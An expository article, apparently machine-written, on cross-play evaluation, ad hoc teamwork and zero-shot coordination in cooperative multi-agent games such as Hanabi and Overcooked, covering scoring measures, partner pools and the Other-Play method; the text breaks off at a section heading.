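# Cross-play and ad hoc teamwork: how well AI agents coordinate with partners they were not trained with

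## What it means to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner

Cross-play means pairing AI agents that were trained separately and measuring how well they work together. Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of building an agent that can join teammates it does not control and has not prepared with. Researchers study both because of a common failure in which an agent works almost perfectly with a copy of itself but badly with anyone else. This matters outside the laboratory, where an agent's partners will often be people or another company's software.

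In a simple driving example, two firms each train a self-driving car in a simulator where every other car is a copy of it. The simulated roads have no markings, and no law says which side to use. One firm's car learns to always keep left, and the other's learns to always keep right. Neither collides with its own copies. When the two cars approach each other on a real road, one moves to its left and the other to its right, which puts them on the same side of the road, and they collide.

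An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has seen so far. Here the two policies are "keep left" and "keep right". The cars share a reward, say 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they crash, so neither gains by tricking the other. Keeping left is a convention, a way of acting that works only if the partner follows it too. The convention is arbitrary because swapping left and right everywhere leaves the task unchanged. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry.

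A best response is the policy that scores highest on average with a given partner or mixture of partners. The best response to a car that keeps left is to keep left. Keeping left is also the best response to a stranger who keeps left with probability 0.7, and it scores 0.7 on average. If strangers are evenly split, no choice of side averages more than 0.5. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where robots that learn to swerve left or right by practising with their own copies crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs.

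In a cooperative game, two optimal policies can fail completely when paired. This does not happen in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess. All optimal policies in such a game are interchangeable, so a program that has found one does not need to account for which one its opponent found. This is one reason programs could reach superhuman play in chess, go and poker by practicing against copies of themselves.

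### The formal setting

Researchers usually write such problems as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information, and "partially observable" that this information may not cover everything that matters. The parts are:

- a set of agents, numbered $1$ to $N$;
- a set of states $S$, where a state $s$ is a full description of the situation, and a distribution $b_0$ from which the starting state comes;
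- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, with $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for the actions of all agents at one step;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take actions $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a rule for how probable each observation is;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a single number that all the agents receive in common;
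- a horizon $T$, the last time step.

At each step agent $i$ receives an observation and draws an action from its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$. The symbol $\tau_i$ stands for the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done up to then. The expected return of a two-agent team is the average total reward over many runs:

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

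Some papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, which doesn't affect the argument here. A best response to $\pi_2$ is any $\pi_1$ that maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. If L means "keep left" and R means "keep right", the two cars have $J(L, L) = J(R, R) = 1$ and $J(L, R) = J(R, L) = 0$. A training method that adjusts both policies to maximise $J$ therefore has two perfect solutions, and which one it reaches depends on chance factors such as the random numbers at the start of training.

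The history $\tau_i$ includes whatever the agent has observed of its partner's moves. Even a fixed policy can therefore act differently with different partners, depending on what each partner did earlier in the same game.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most experiments in this field use one of two games. The first is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed as a test for AI. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

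On a turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it ("your first and third cards are red"). This uses up one of eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins back a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it stays on the table. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

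The game ends when the players complete all five stacks, when they lose their third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has taken a last turn. Each card on a stack is worth one point, for a maximum of 25.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use conventions to convey more with each hint. For example, a player who hears that one card is red may infer that it is playable now, since a teammate probably wouldn't have given the hint otherwise. People reason this way from their first game, but learning agents develop stranger conventions. In one set of training runs, Bard and colleagues found an agent that used colour hints to mean "your fourth card is probably safe to discard", while another agent trained with the same algorithm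 used the choice of colour to show which card to play.

Researchers score lost Hanabi games in two ways. If a team has 14 cards on the stacks when it loses its third life, the published rules give it zero, and Bard and colleagues follow them. Much of the earlier research let the team keep its 14 points. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) do the same in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* because they think it is fairer to partners who have just met. The choice may have little effect when copies of the same agent play together, because they do not misread each other and rarely run out of lives. Bard and colleagues saw signs of a considerable effect with unfamiliar partners, where an average of 9 with points kept may be close to 0 under the published rules.

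In the simplified research version of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a serving counter. Both earn the same reward for each delivery made before time runs out. Both can see the whole kitchen, and the difficulty lies in working out who does which job and who gives way. If one cook expects to circulate clockwise and the other counterclockwise, they will block each other in a narrow corridor.

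### Two meanings of self-play

The term "self-play" refers to both a way of training an agent and a way of testing one, and papers switch between the two meanings. In self-play training, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. A self-play score is an agent's average result when teamed with a copy of itself, regardless of how the agent was made.

SmartBot, a Hanabi program with hand-written rules, was never trained, but it still relies on its partner following the same rules. Bard and colleagues report that it averages 22.99 in two-player self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself. When they paired it with one of their learning agents, SmartBot crashed every time because the agent made moves that SmartBot's code treats as impossible. Simple fixes only got the pair to a score of zero.

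An agent can learn from human play and still be tested with partners it wasn't trained with. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a bot to imitate human moves from 208,974 online games. They had each version of the bot play 1,000 games with itself and kept the one with the highest score. A high self-play score is evidence that an agent's habits work together, but it doesn't show whether they work with another player's.

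### Where the two research problems came from

The older line of work began with robot football. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, pointed out that nearly all methods for coordinating a team assumed that one group had developed the whole team. They studied a single robot player that joins an existing team without knowing its members' skills, strategies or ways of coordinating, and tested one technique that adapted to the team and one that predicted its behaviour.

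Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), presented this as a general challenge to the field and gave it the name still used today, ad hoc teamwork. Their example is a cyclist who falls in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run to help, and they have to work out who does what without a common language or any idea who has a phone or knows first aid. Stone and colleagues expected robots to face the same situation, for example when rescue teams from different parts of the world bring their machines to one earthquake site.

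They also proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents, using a pool of potential teammates and a range of tasks. The pool may include agents that are unaware they are on a team. The evaluator draws a task and a team from the pool that can do it adequately, then replaces one randomly chosen member with the first candidate and records the score. The evaluator does the same with the second candidate in that place, and repeats the whole process many times. The candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate, but only for that pool and those tasks.

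Stone and colleagues imagined a pick-up match at RoboCup, the annual robot football championship, with robots whose programmers had arranged nothing beforehand. Genter, Laue and Stone describe a competition of this kind that RoboCup began in 2013. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) counted 464 papers that used the phrase "ad hoc teamwork". They define the problem by three assumptions: the newcomer has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates in advance, it cannot change how they work, and everyone shares a common objective, even if some also have harmless goals of their own.

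Hu and colleagues introduced the newer problem of zero-shot coordination in 2020, framing it from the perspective of the designers instead of the newcomer. For example, several firms will build autonomous vehicles that meet in traffic situations nobody foresaw, so the firms cannot agree in advance on what to do in each one. The problem is to find a learning rule that they should all adopt. The firms are allowed to agree on a training method, but not on labels such as which side counts as "left". Each firm then trains its own agents, and the agents meet once, with no earlier data about each other and no time for further training.

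Treutlein and colleagues object that the 2020 version lets designers share too much. If designers can agree on every detail of an algorithm, they can build in an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, which is effectively a convention. Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not code, parameters or random seeds.

### How the answers differ

The goal in ad hoc teamwork is to design one agent that works well with whatever teammates it finds. In zero-shot coordination, the goal is to find a rule for everybody to use, so that the resulting agents work well with each other. The example of the two cars shows that these problems can have opposite answers. Suppose each driver has a third option, which is to stop, fold in the mirrors and inch past down the middle. Suppose also that this works only if both drivers do it, and that it earns 0.8 because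 it is slow.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner inches past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inch past | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Someone building an ad hoc driver who sees that half the cars keep left and half keep right picks a side and scores 0.5 on average. Inching past would score zero because no other driver does it. But designers who must choose a common rule, and cannot tell each other which side is which, should all choose inching past, which scores 0.8. Either driver would score zero in the other's traffic. Treutlein and colleagues compare these two design problems using a game about matching levers.

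Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all the agents have identical rewards. This describes the test fairly but leaves out what Hu and colleagues thought was distinctive about zero-shot coordination, that the choice of learning rule shapes the partner as well as the agent. Ad hoc teamwork research also tends to give the newcomer more information about its teammates. Much of it studies how to work out a teammate's habits during play, and for Hanabi, Bard and colleagues recommend showing the agent ten of its future teammates' games before it joins them.

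### Is ad hoc teamwork hopeless?

Cui and colleagues object to the goal of ad hoc teamwork, which they take to be playing well with any policy that has a good self-play score. They argue that this goal fails in Hanabi because there is little overlap between policies that score well with their copies and policies that anyone could coordinate with. For example, one partner might use a red hint to mean "discard" and another might use it to mean "play", so no response to the hint is right for both, however clever the newcomer is. In their own ad hoc tests, they therefore left out ordinary self-play agents and used partners with codes that another player could reasonably follow, such as a bot that nearly always hints the rank of a playable card.

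I find the arithmetic behind this hard to dispute.

If traffic is evenly split between left and right, no driver can average more than 0.5 at a first meeting. That limit depends on the mix of partners. If 90 per cent of cars keep left, a newcomer that keeps left averages 0.9. Even with an even split, a driver may do better than 0.5 if the task lasts long enough to watch a partner before committing. People often manage something similar. Bard and colleagues note that human Hanabi players routinely play well with strangers without agreeing on anything beforehand.

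Real partners are not built for zero-shot coordination. Stone and colleagues discuss a case in which a capable agent works with a simpler one that knows less and always repeats whichever action has worked best so far. They rule out improving the simpler agent, which "is what it is" because it is old software that nobody can alter or because somebody else programmed it. A human partner can't be redesigned either. Zero-shot coordination avoids the problem of incompatible habits by assuming that everyone has adopted a suitable rule. Hu and colleagues say that their agents need to work well only with others optimised for the same setting, so they may not work well with partners that follow different rules.

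Hu and colleagues nonetheless hope that the approach will carry over to people. They argue that if agents from separate runs of one training method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with agents from a different method, let alone with humans. Testing compatibility between runs is therefore an easy way to rule out bad candidates. Passing the test is weaker evidence about how agents will do with people than failing it, because no designer chose how people learn.

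## How self-play and cross-play are measured

An agent's score in a cooperative game depends on its partner, so every measure of coordination has to specify which partners it averages over. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) defined four such measures. Earlier papers had mostly reported the first two and called the second "cross-play", although it covers only partners trained with the same method.

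### The four formulas

The formulas score a training algorithm instead of a single agent, because rerunning an algorithm with different random numbers usually produces a different agent. Let $\alpha$ be an algorithm and $\Pi_\alpha$ the distribution of policies it produces. As before, $J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ is the expected return when $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ play as a team.

The self-play score pairs each agent with its own copy:

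$$S_{\text{self}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \Pi_\alpha}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_i)\right]$$

The intra-algorithm cross-play score takes two agents from separate runs of the same algorithm:

$$S_{\text{intra}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \Pi_\alpha,\ \pi_j \sim \Pi_\alpha}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right]$$

A driving program that learns to keep left in half its training runs and right in the other half has a self-play score of 1 and an intra-algorithm score of 0.5.

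For the inter-algorithm cross-play score, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of algorithms under comparison. The partner now comes from any algorithm $\beta$ in the set except $\alpha$ itself:

$$S_{\text{inter}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta \in \mathcal{C} \setminus \{\alpha\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \Pi_\alpha,\ \pi_j \sim \Pi_\beta}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right]$$

The fourth measure is a one-sided version of the third. Lucas and Allen worried that a set full of algorithms designed for meeting strangers would favour other algorithms designed for the same purpose. They therefore let $\mathcal{B}$ be the algorithms that nobody built for zero-shot coordination, and drew partners only from those:

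$$S_{\text{one-sided}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta \in \mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \Pi_\alpha,\ \pi_j \sim \Pi_\beta}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right], \qquad \alpha \in \mathcal{C} \setminus \mathcal{B}$$

In practice an evaluator has a few agents from each algorithm and averages over those. The agents on hand make up the experiment pool.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix has one row and one column for each agent in the pool, and each cell holds the average score of that pair. Here is an invented one for Hanabi, with two agents from algorithm A and two from algorithm B:

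| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 24 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| A2 | 4 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| B1 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 18 |
| B2 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 20 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, 24 for A and 20 for B. The off-diagonal cells that pair agents from separate runs of the same algorithm give the intra-algorithm scores, 4 for A and 18 for B. The cells that pair A with B average 9, and since the pool contains no other algorithms, 9 is the inter-algorithm score of both. A therefore ranks higher by self-play score, while B ranks higher by intra-algorithm score.

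Now suppose a third algorithm, C, joins the pool and averages 3 with A and 15 with B. A's inter-algorithm score falls to (9 + 3) / 2 = 6, and B's rises to (9 + 15) / 2 = 12. B now looks twice as good as A, although neither was retrained and they still average 9 together.

The score can also depend on how many agents come from each algorithm, because the formula does not fix each algorithm's weight. If the evaluator averages over agents, A scores 8 when the pool has ten agents from B and two from C, but 4 when it has two from B and ten from C.

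Averaging a matrix also discards information. Lucas and Allen illustrate this with a guessing game. Player 1 sees either a cat or a dog and can send Player 2 a 0 or a 1. Player 2 then names the animal, scoring 10 points if right and minus 10 if wrong. Player 1 can also give up 5 points to lift a curtain and let Player 2 see the animal. The matrix for ten agents trained with ordinary self-play was a checkerboard, because pairs that happened to use the same code scored the maximum and pairs with opposite codes scored the minimum. If about half the runs settle on each code, the average over pairs is near zero, which no pair actually scores. Agents that always lift the curtain score 5 with each other every time, so their matrix is uniform.

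In 2019, Bard and colleagues published an early cross-play matrix for Hanabi. It covered ten agents from separate runs of one learning algorithm and one agent trained with another algorithm, Rainbow. Each pair played 1,000 games. The scores on the diagonal, where each agent played with itself, were 20 or more. Scores were much lower when different agents played together, and some agents scored close to zero with every other agent.

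Bard and colleagues included just one Rainbow agent because separate Rainbow runs had learned nearly identical strategies. They suspected that the runs were similar partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left room for few conventions. A matrix of ten Rainbow agents would presumably have shown excellent cross-play, even though Rainbow was not designed to learn the same strategy in every run. Agreement between runs can therefore result from a learner's limitations.

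In games with more than two players, Bard and colleagues recommend filling the remaining seats with copies of one partner. If the partners were different agents, the team might fail because those partners could not work with one another. Each cell in a four-player matrix is then the score of one copy of the row agent playing with three copies of the column agent, so swapping row and column gives a different team.

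### The Hanabi competition

A Hanabi competition held in 2018 and 2019 tested both self-play and cross-play. It had a "Mirror" track, in which agents played with copies of themselves, and a "Mixed" track, in which they played with other entries. Lucas and Allen give the winning scores as 20.6 out of 25 in the Mirror track and 13.2 in the Mixed track.

According to Bard and colleagues, the 2018 edition had only three submissions and two sample agents. James Goodman's program won both tracks by searching ahead through possible games, choosing its moves from nine hand-written rules. In the Mixed track, it also estimated which of several known policies its partner was following. Bard and colleagues doubted that this would work as well with partners built from rules outside the published ones. The competition let teams keep their points when they ran out of lives, which probably inflates the Mixed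 score more than the Mirror score.

### A tournament of 128 agents

Lucas and Allen then ran a much larger comparison in two-player Hanabi. They collected 104 agents trained for earlier papers and added 24 of their own. Every agent played 2,500 games with each agent in the pool, including itself. With the two orders of each pair counted separately, this makes 16,384 pairings and almost 41 million games.

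The agents came from nine algorithms, which combine the following parts:

- IQL is independent Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring.
- VDN adds an estimate of the value of the team's joint action.
- SAD, the Simplified Action Decoder, builds on VDN. During training it gives an agent extra information about its teammate's actions.
- AUX is an additional exercise in which the agent predicts facts about its own hidden cards, such as whether a card is playable.
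- OP is Other-Play, the relabelling method that Hu and colleagues proposed along with zero-shot coordination.
- OBL is Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents not to read hidden meaning into past moves.
- AP is Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, which trains an agent with a partner that varies its style of play.

| Algorithm | Agents | Self-play | Intra-algorithm | Inter-algorithm | One-sided |
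|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 12 | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 13 | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 25 | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD+AUX | 25 | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD+OP | 12 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD+AUX+OP | 12 | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| OBL | 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD+AP | 12 | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD+AUX+AP | 12 | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

The first three algorithms have no one-sided score because they serve as the partners in that test.

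Seven of the nine self-play scores lie between 23.8 and 24.2, so self-play barely separates these algorithms. Their intra-algorithm scores range from 4.5 to 24.2. A SAD agent scores more than 19 points lower with an agent from another SAD run than with a copy of itself. An OBL agent scores the same with either kind of partner, since separate OBL runs arrive at essentially the same policy. But OBL has the lowest inter-algorithm score in the table, 5.2, and averages 1.0 with partners from IQL, VDN and SAD.

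Lucas and Allen stress that Any-Play has the lowest self-play scores and the highest inter-algorithm scores. This is true of SAD+AUX+AP, which has the top inter-algorithm score of 14.2, but not of SAD+AP, which scores 10.3 and ranks sixth of nine, behind plain IQL. Adding Any-Play alone to SAD raises the inter-algorithm score by 3.0 points, while adding the card-prediction exercise alone raises it by 5.8, although that exercise was not meant to help with unfamiliar partners.

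In the one-sided column, even the best algorithm averages only 7.4 out of 25 with partners that were not designed to play with unfamiliar agents. The two Other-Play variants do no better than SAD+AUX without Other-Play. These scores would probably be lower under the published rules, since Lucas and Allen also let losing teams keep their points.

### One algorithm changes the correlations

Lucas and Allen also calculated the Pearson correlation between the measures across algorithms. This is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The correlation between intra- and inter-algorithm scores was 0.24, which suggests that how well agents from separate runs of the same algorithm coordinate is a weak predictor of how well they coordinate with agents trained by other algorithms.

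The figure depends heavily on OBL. For each algorithm, let $x$ be its intra-algorithm score and $y$ its inter-algorithm score, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages over the algorithms. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \ \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}}$$

For all nine algorithms the averages are 15.3 and 10.6. OBL lies 8.9 above the first and 5.4 below the second, so it contributes about −48 to the sum on top. The other eight together contribute about +86. The result is

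$$r = \frac{37.9}{\sqrt{340.5 \times 70.4}} \approx 0.24$$

Leaving out OBL's row changes the averages to 14.2 and 11.3, and the same formula gives

$$r = \frac{92.3}{\sqrt{251.4 \times 37.1}} \approx 0.95$$

The table below repeats this for every pair of measures. The middle column gives the published values, and the last column gives values calculated from the rounded scores above, excluding OBL.

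| Measures compared | Published | Without OBL |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play and intra-algorithm | 0.055 | −0.10 |
| Self-play and inter-algorithm | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Intra- and inter-algorithm | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Self-play and one-sided | −0.55 | −0.69 |
| Intra-algorithm and one-sided | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| Inter-algorithm and one-sided | 0.89 | 0.28 |

One published value looks wrong. The six algorithms with a one-sided score give about −0.59 for intra-algorithm against one-sided, where the paper prints −0.08.

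Lucas and Allen interpret the correlation of −0.23 as a sign that conventions specific to one algorithm may raise its self-play score while lowering its score with other algorithms. Without OBL, that correlation nearly disappears, and so does most of the strong agreement (0.89) between the two kinds of inter-algorithm score.

The 0.95 can't be taken as the true figure, because OBL's score is not a measurement error. The inter-algorithm measure was designed to detect algorithms like OBL, whose agents work perfectly with each other and badly with everyone else. The 0.95 also comes from only eight algorithms, six of which are variants of SAD, so they may agree with the pool for the same reason they agree among themselves. Their scores also include games with the five OBL agents as partners.

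Agreement between runs predicted compatibility well among closely related algorithms, but very poorly for the algorithm that learned differently.

### Who is in the pool

Most agents in the pool use SAD. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen collected, 92 build on VDN, and 74 of those include SAD. All 24 Any-Play agents also use SAD, for a total of 98 out of 128. OBL does not use SAD, but about 80 per cent of its partners in inter-algorithm games did.

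Lucas and Allen recognised the problem but argued that it did not help their own method. SAD scores worse than IQL and VDN in this pool, although so many of the agents there are related to it, so building Any-Play on SAD may even have been a handicap. This argument is fair for plain SAD but less convincing for the winning agents, because they are built directly on SAD+AUX, which already scored 13.1 without Any-Play.

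The SAD family doesn't account for all of OBL's low scores either. The one-sided test has 25 partners from SAD and 25 from IQL and VDN, and OBL averages 1.0 over the 50. Even if it scored zero with every SAD agent, it would average only 2 with the others. If the inter-algorithm score also weights every partner equally, OBL must average about 8 with the agents outside the one-sided test, which were trained with the card-prediction exercise, Other-Play or Any-Play.

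The published standard errors, all 0.02 or less, do not account for these effects. They are small because the agents played so many games, and they estimate only how much the scores would vary if the same 128 agents played again. Choosing different agents could change a score by several points.

A later experiment shows how large such a movement can be. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) collected publicly available Hanabi agents and had each pair play 125 games. The agents included many of the same algorithms, plus five bots with hand-written rules, one of which plays at random, and a program that searches ahead from an agreed convention. Eight of the roughly twenty kinds of agent belong to the SAD family.

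They used OBL at four levels. Level 1 learns to play from the visible facts of the game alone, and each later level learns on the assumption that its partner plays like the level before. Siu and colleagues report inter-algorithm scores for the three levels that they later tested with people:

| Agent | Pool of 2022 | Pool of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play with AUX | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play with AUX | 14.2 | 16.1 |
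| OBL, level 1 | – | 12.5 |
| OBL, level 2 | – | 14.8 |
| OBL, level 4 | – | 13.5 |
| OBL, level 5 | 5.2 | – |

OBL went from last place, 9 points behind the winner, to within 4 points of the top at all three levels. Other-Play and Any-Play swapped places. Lucas and Allen had warned that inter-algorithm scores from different pools are not comparable, so these changes don't show that any agent improved. Both papers score lost games the same way, so the scoring rule is unlikely to explain the jump.

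Several other things changed at once. The OBL agents were from different levels, SAD's relatives took up a smaller share of the list, and the rule-based bots included SmartBot, which uses common human conventions. An OBL agent could also meet agents from neighbouring levels, and those games would raise its average if they counted as inter-algorithm. The published averages do not separate these causes. Scores also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points for OBL at level 4, which fits an agent that does very well with some partners and very badly with others.

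Siu and colleagues concluded that changing the pool could make inter-algorithm scores agree more or less closely with people's opinions of the agents. In their own pool, people liked the two highest-scoring agents less than the OBL agents. They called for a principled way to select the pool but did not propose one.

### Building test partners on purpose

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, tried to replace the pool of existing agents with test partners that evaluators construct for the purpose. They argued that in ordinary cross-play, some test partners may closely resemble the partners that one of the competing agents trained with, which gives that agent an unfair advantage. If evaluators remove the overlapping partners, different agents no longer face the same test.

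Their method first generates a large number of candidate partners. It assumes that a designer can describe what a future partner might want as a reward for certain events. In Overcooked, one cook might get a bonus for putting onions in the pot and a penalty for carrying plates. If $r$ is the normal reward of the game, $\phi$ records which events have just occurred and $w$ is a list of weights, the partner's reward is

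$$r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + \phi(s, a)^\top w$$

The program draws many sets of weights. It limits the size of the weights and the number of weighted events to avoid very odd behaviour. The normal reward stays in the sum so that the partner is still rewarded when soup is served. For each set of weights, one agent trains on the reward $r_w$ alongside a second agent that trains on the normal reward. The first becomes a candidate test partner, and the second is an approximate best response to it.

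The next step is to choose a small set of partners that demand different skills. Wang and colleagues compare the partners' best responses rather than the partners' own behavior, because two cooks can behave differently and still require the same response. They count how often each event occurs when a best response plays with its partner and write the counts as a vector $\theta_i$. The similarity of two best responses is $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix $K$.

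Suppose, for example, that two best responses have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The diagonal entries of $K$ are 1 and the others are 0, so the determinant is 1. If the second vector is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the similarity is 0.8 and the determinant drops to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the two best responses are identical, the determinant is 0 and the second partner adds nothing to the test. The program samples many subsets of candidates, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one. It then adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners, from when the team scored about half as much in training.

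The last step is the score. Average points are misleading when some partners are much more capable than others. Suppose the best possible result is 200 with one cook and 40 with another, and an agent gets 100 with the first and 36 with the second. The first cook supplies most of the points, but the agent handled the second cook far better. Wang and colleagues divide each result by what the best response achieves with the same partner, which gives 0.5 and 0.9. For two players, their measure, best-response proximity, is

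$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi) = \underset{j}{\text{IQM}}\ \frac{J(\pi, \pi_j)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_j), \pi_j)}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is a test partner and $\widehat{BR}(\pi_j)$ is the approximate best response to it. IQM is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

The interquartile mean makes the score less sensitive to a few extreme results. It also discards the lowest quarter, so an agent could fail completely with one partner in five and keep the same score. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread alongside it, but the range they suggest also covers only the middle half of the results. For a robot or a car, an evaluator may most need to know about the worst partners. The score's denominator also comes from a training run, and if that run produces a mediocre response to a partner, every agent tested with that partner looks better than it should.

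Wang and colleagues checked their method against results with human partners in two Overcooked kitchens. They ranked five training algorithms by their scores with people, then by their scores with each of three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives the rank correlation between each artificial-partner ranking and the human-partner ranking, where 1 means the same order.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
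|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents from self-play training | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five algorithms, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the difference between the first two rows is weak evidence. All the tests also ranked ordinary self-play training last, which makes part of the agreement easy to obtain. The clearest failure was in Counter Circuit, where the test with self-play partners ranked first an algorithm that came fourth with people.

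How clearly a test separates algorithms also depends on the task. In two of the most widely used Overcooked kitchens, Wang and colleagues found that the algorithms were hard to tell apart and self-play training did well. Differences were clearer in kitchens where the cooks had to share more resources or make several recipes. In a football task with three attackers, self-play training scored 0.20 on their measure, while six methods designed for unfamiliar partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81. Most of those six had overlapping confidence intervals, so the test separated them from self-play better than from one another.

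A designer still has to write the list of events and set the limits on the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a thorough understanding of the task, that no list is likely to be complete, and that such rewards may not fully represent real partners. The result still depends on the pool, but other researchers can see and change the assumptions behind it.

### How recent tests choose partners

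In 2019 Bard and colleagues expected the field to settle on standard sets of Hanabi agents, some for training and others held back for testing. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists Hanabi as an environment where agents can be tested with unseen partners, but not in a standard way. The 2025 Hanabi pool of Siu and colleagues depended on what other researchers had released, and it contained no bots trained on human games because their makers had not made them public.

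Jing and colleagues separate training partners from test partners by how they were made. Their benchmark uses a newer version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. During training, an agent plays with partners trained by reinforcement learning, using four algorithms intended to produce varied teammates. In the main test, it plays only with partners that follow hand-written rules. This greatly reduces the risk of overlap between the two groups. The files that assign partners to kitchens are public, so others can repeat the test.

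The hand-written partners form four families, ordered by how much they can do without help. Partners in the first family contribute little on their own. Those in the second keep to their own part of the kitchen, those in the third follow a fixed sequence of jobs, and those in the fourth choose whatever job is most useful at the moment.

Jing and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random. With the fourth family of partners, it averaged between 35 and 40 points in four of the six kitchens, while the two main trained agents scored 40, so the partner was doing nearly all the work. With the first family, no agent averaged more than 1 point in any kitchen. Over all families and kitchens, the trained agents averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and the random agent averaged 7.4.

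An agent that contributes nothing can still score respectably if its partners are competent. Researchers can reveal this by reporting results for each family of partners and including a random agent for comparison. The split between learned and hand-written partners measures how an agent copes with behaviour unlike that in its training, but researchers invent the hand-written partners' rules, and future partners may not resemble them.

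## Other-Play: training against relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play in 2020 to train agents that will work with unfamiliar partners. As in self-play, the agent practises with a copy of itself, but Other-Play randomly changes the copy's labels in each game, so the pair can't rely on a habit such as "always go left".

### The lever game

Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers have a reward of 1, two strangers can only guess, and their average reward is 0.1.

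If the reward for one lever is reduced to 0.9, self-play training ignores that lever, because an agent practising with its copy can always get 1 from another. Each training run settles on one of the nine levers worth 1, and agents from two runs choose the same one with probability 1/9, so they average about 0.11. If both pulled the 0.9 lever, they would get 0.9 every time. Strangers can each work out that they should choose it, because it is the only lever that can be told apart from the rest. The best result they can achieve is therefore 0.9, compared with 0.1 when all ten levers had the same reward.

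Let $p$ be the probability that a player pulls the 0.9 lever. A player who can't tell the other nine apart spreads the remaining probability evenly over them. If both players do this, their average is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

The expected payoff is 0.11 at $p = 0$, 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $p = 1$, so choosing randomly between the two kinds of lever works badly. Hu and colleagues trained agents for this game from 30 random starting points. The Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners they had not trained with, while the self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed with unfamiliar partners.

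### Symmetries

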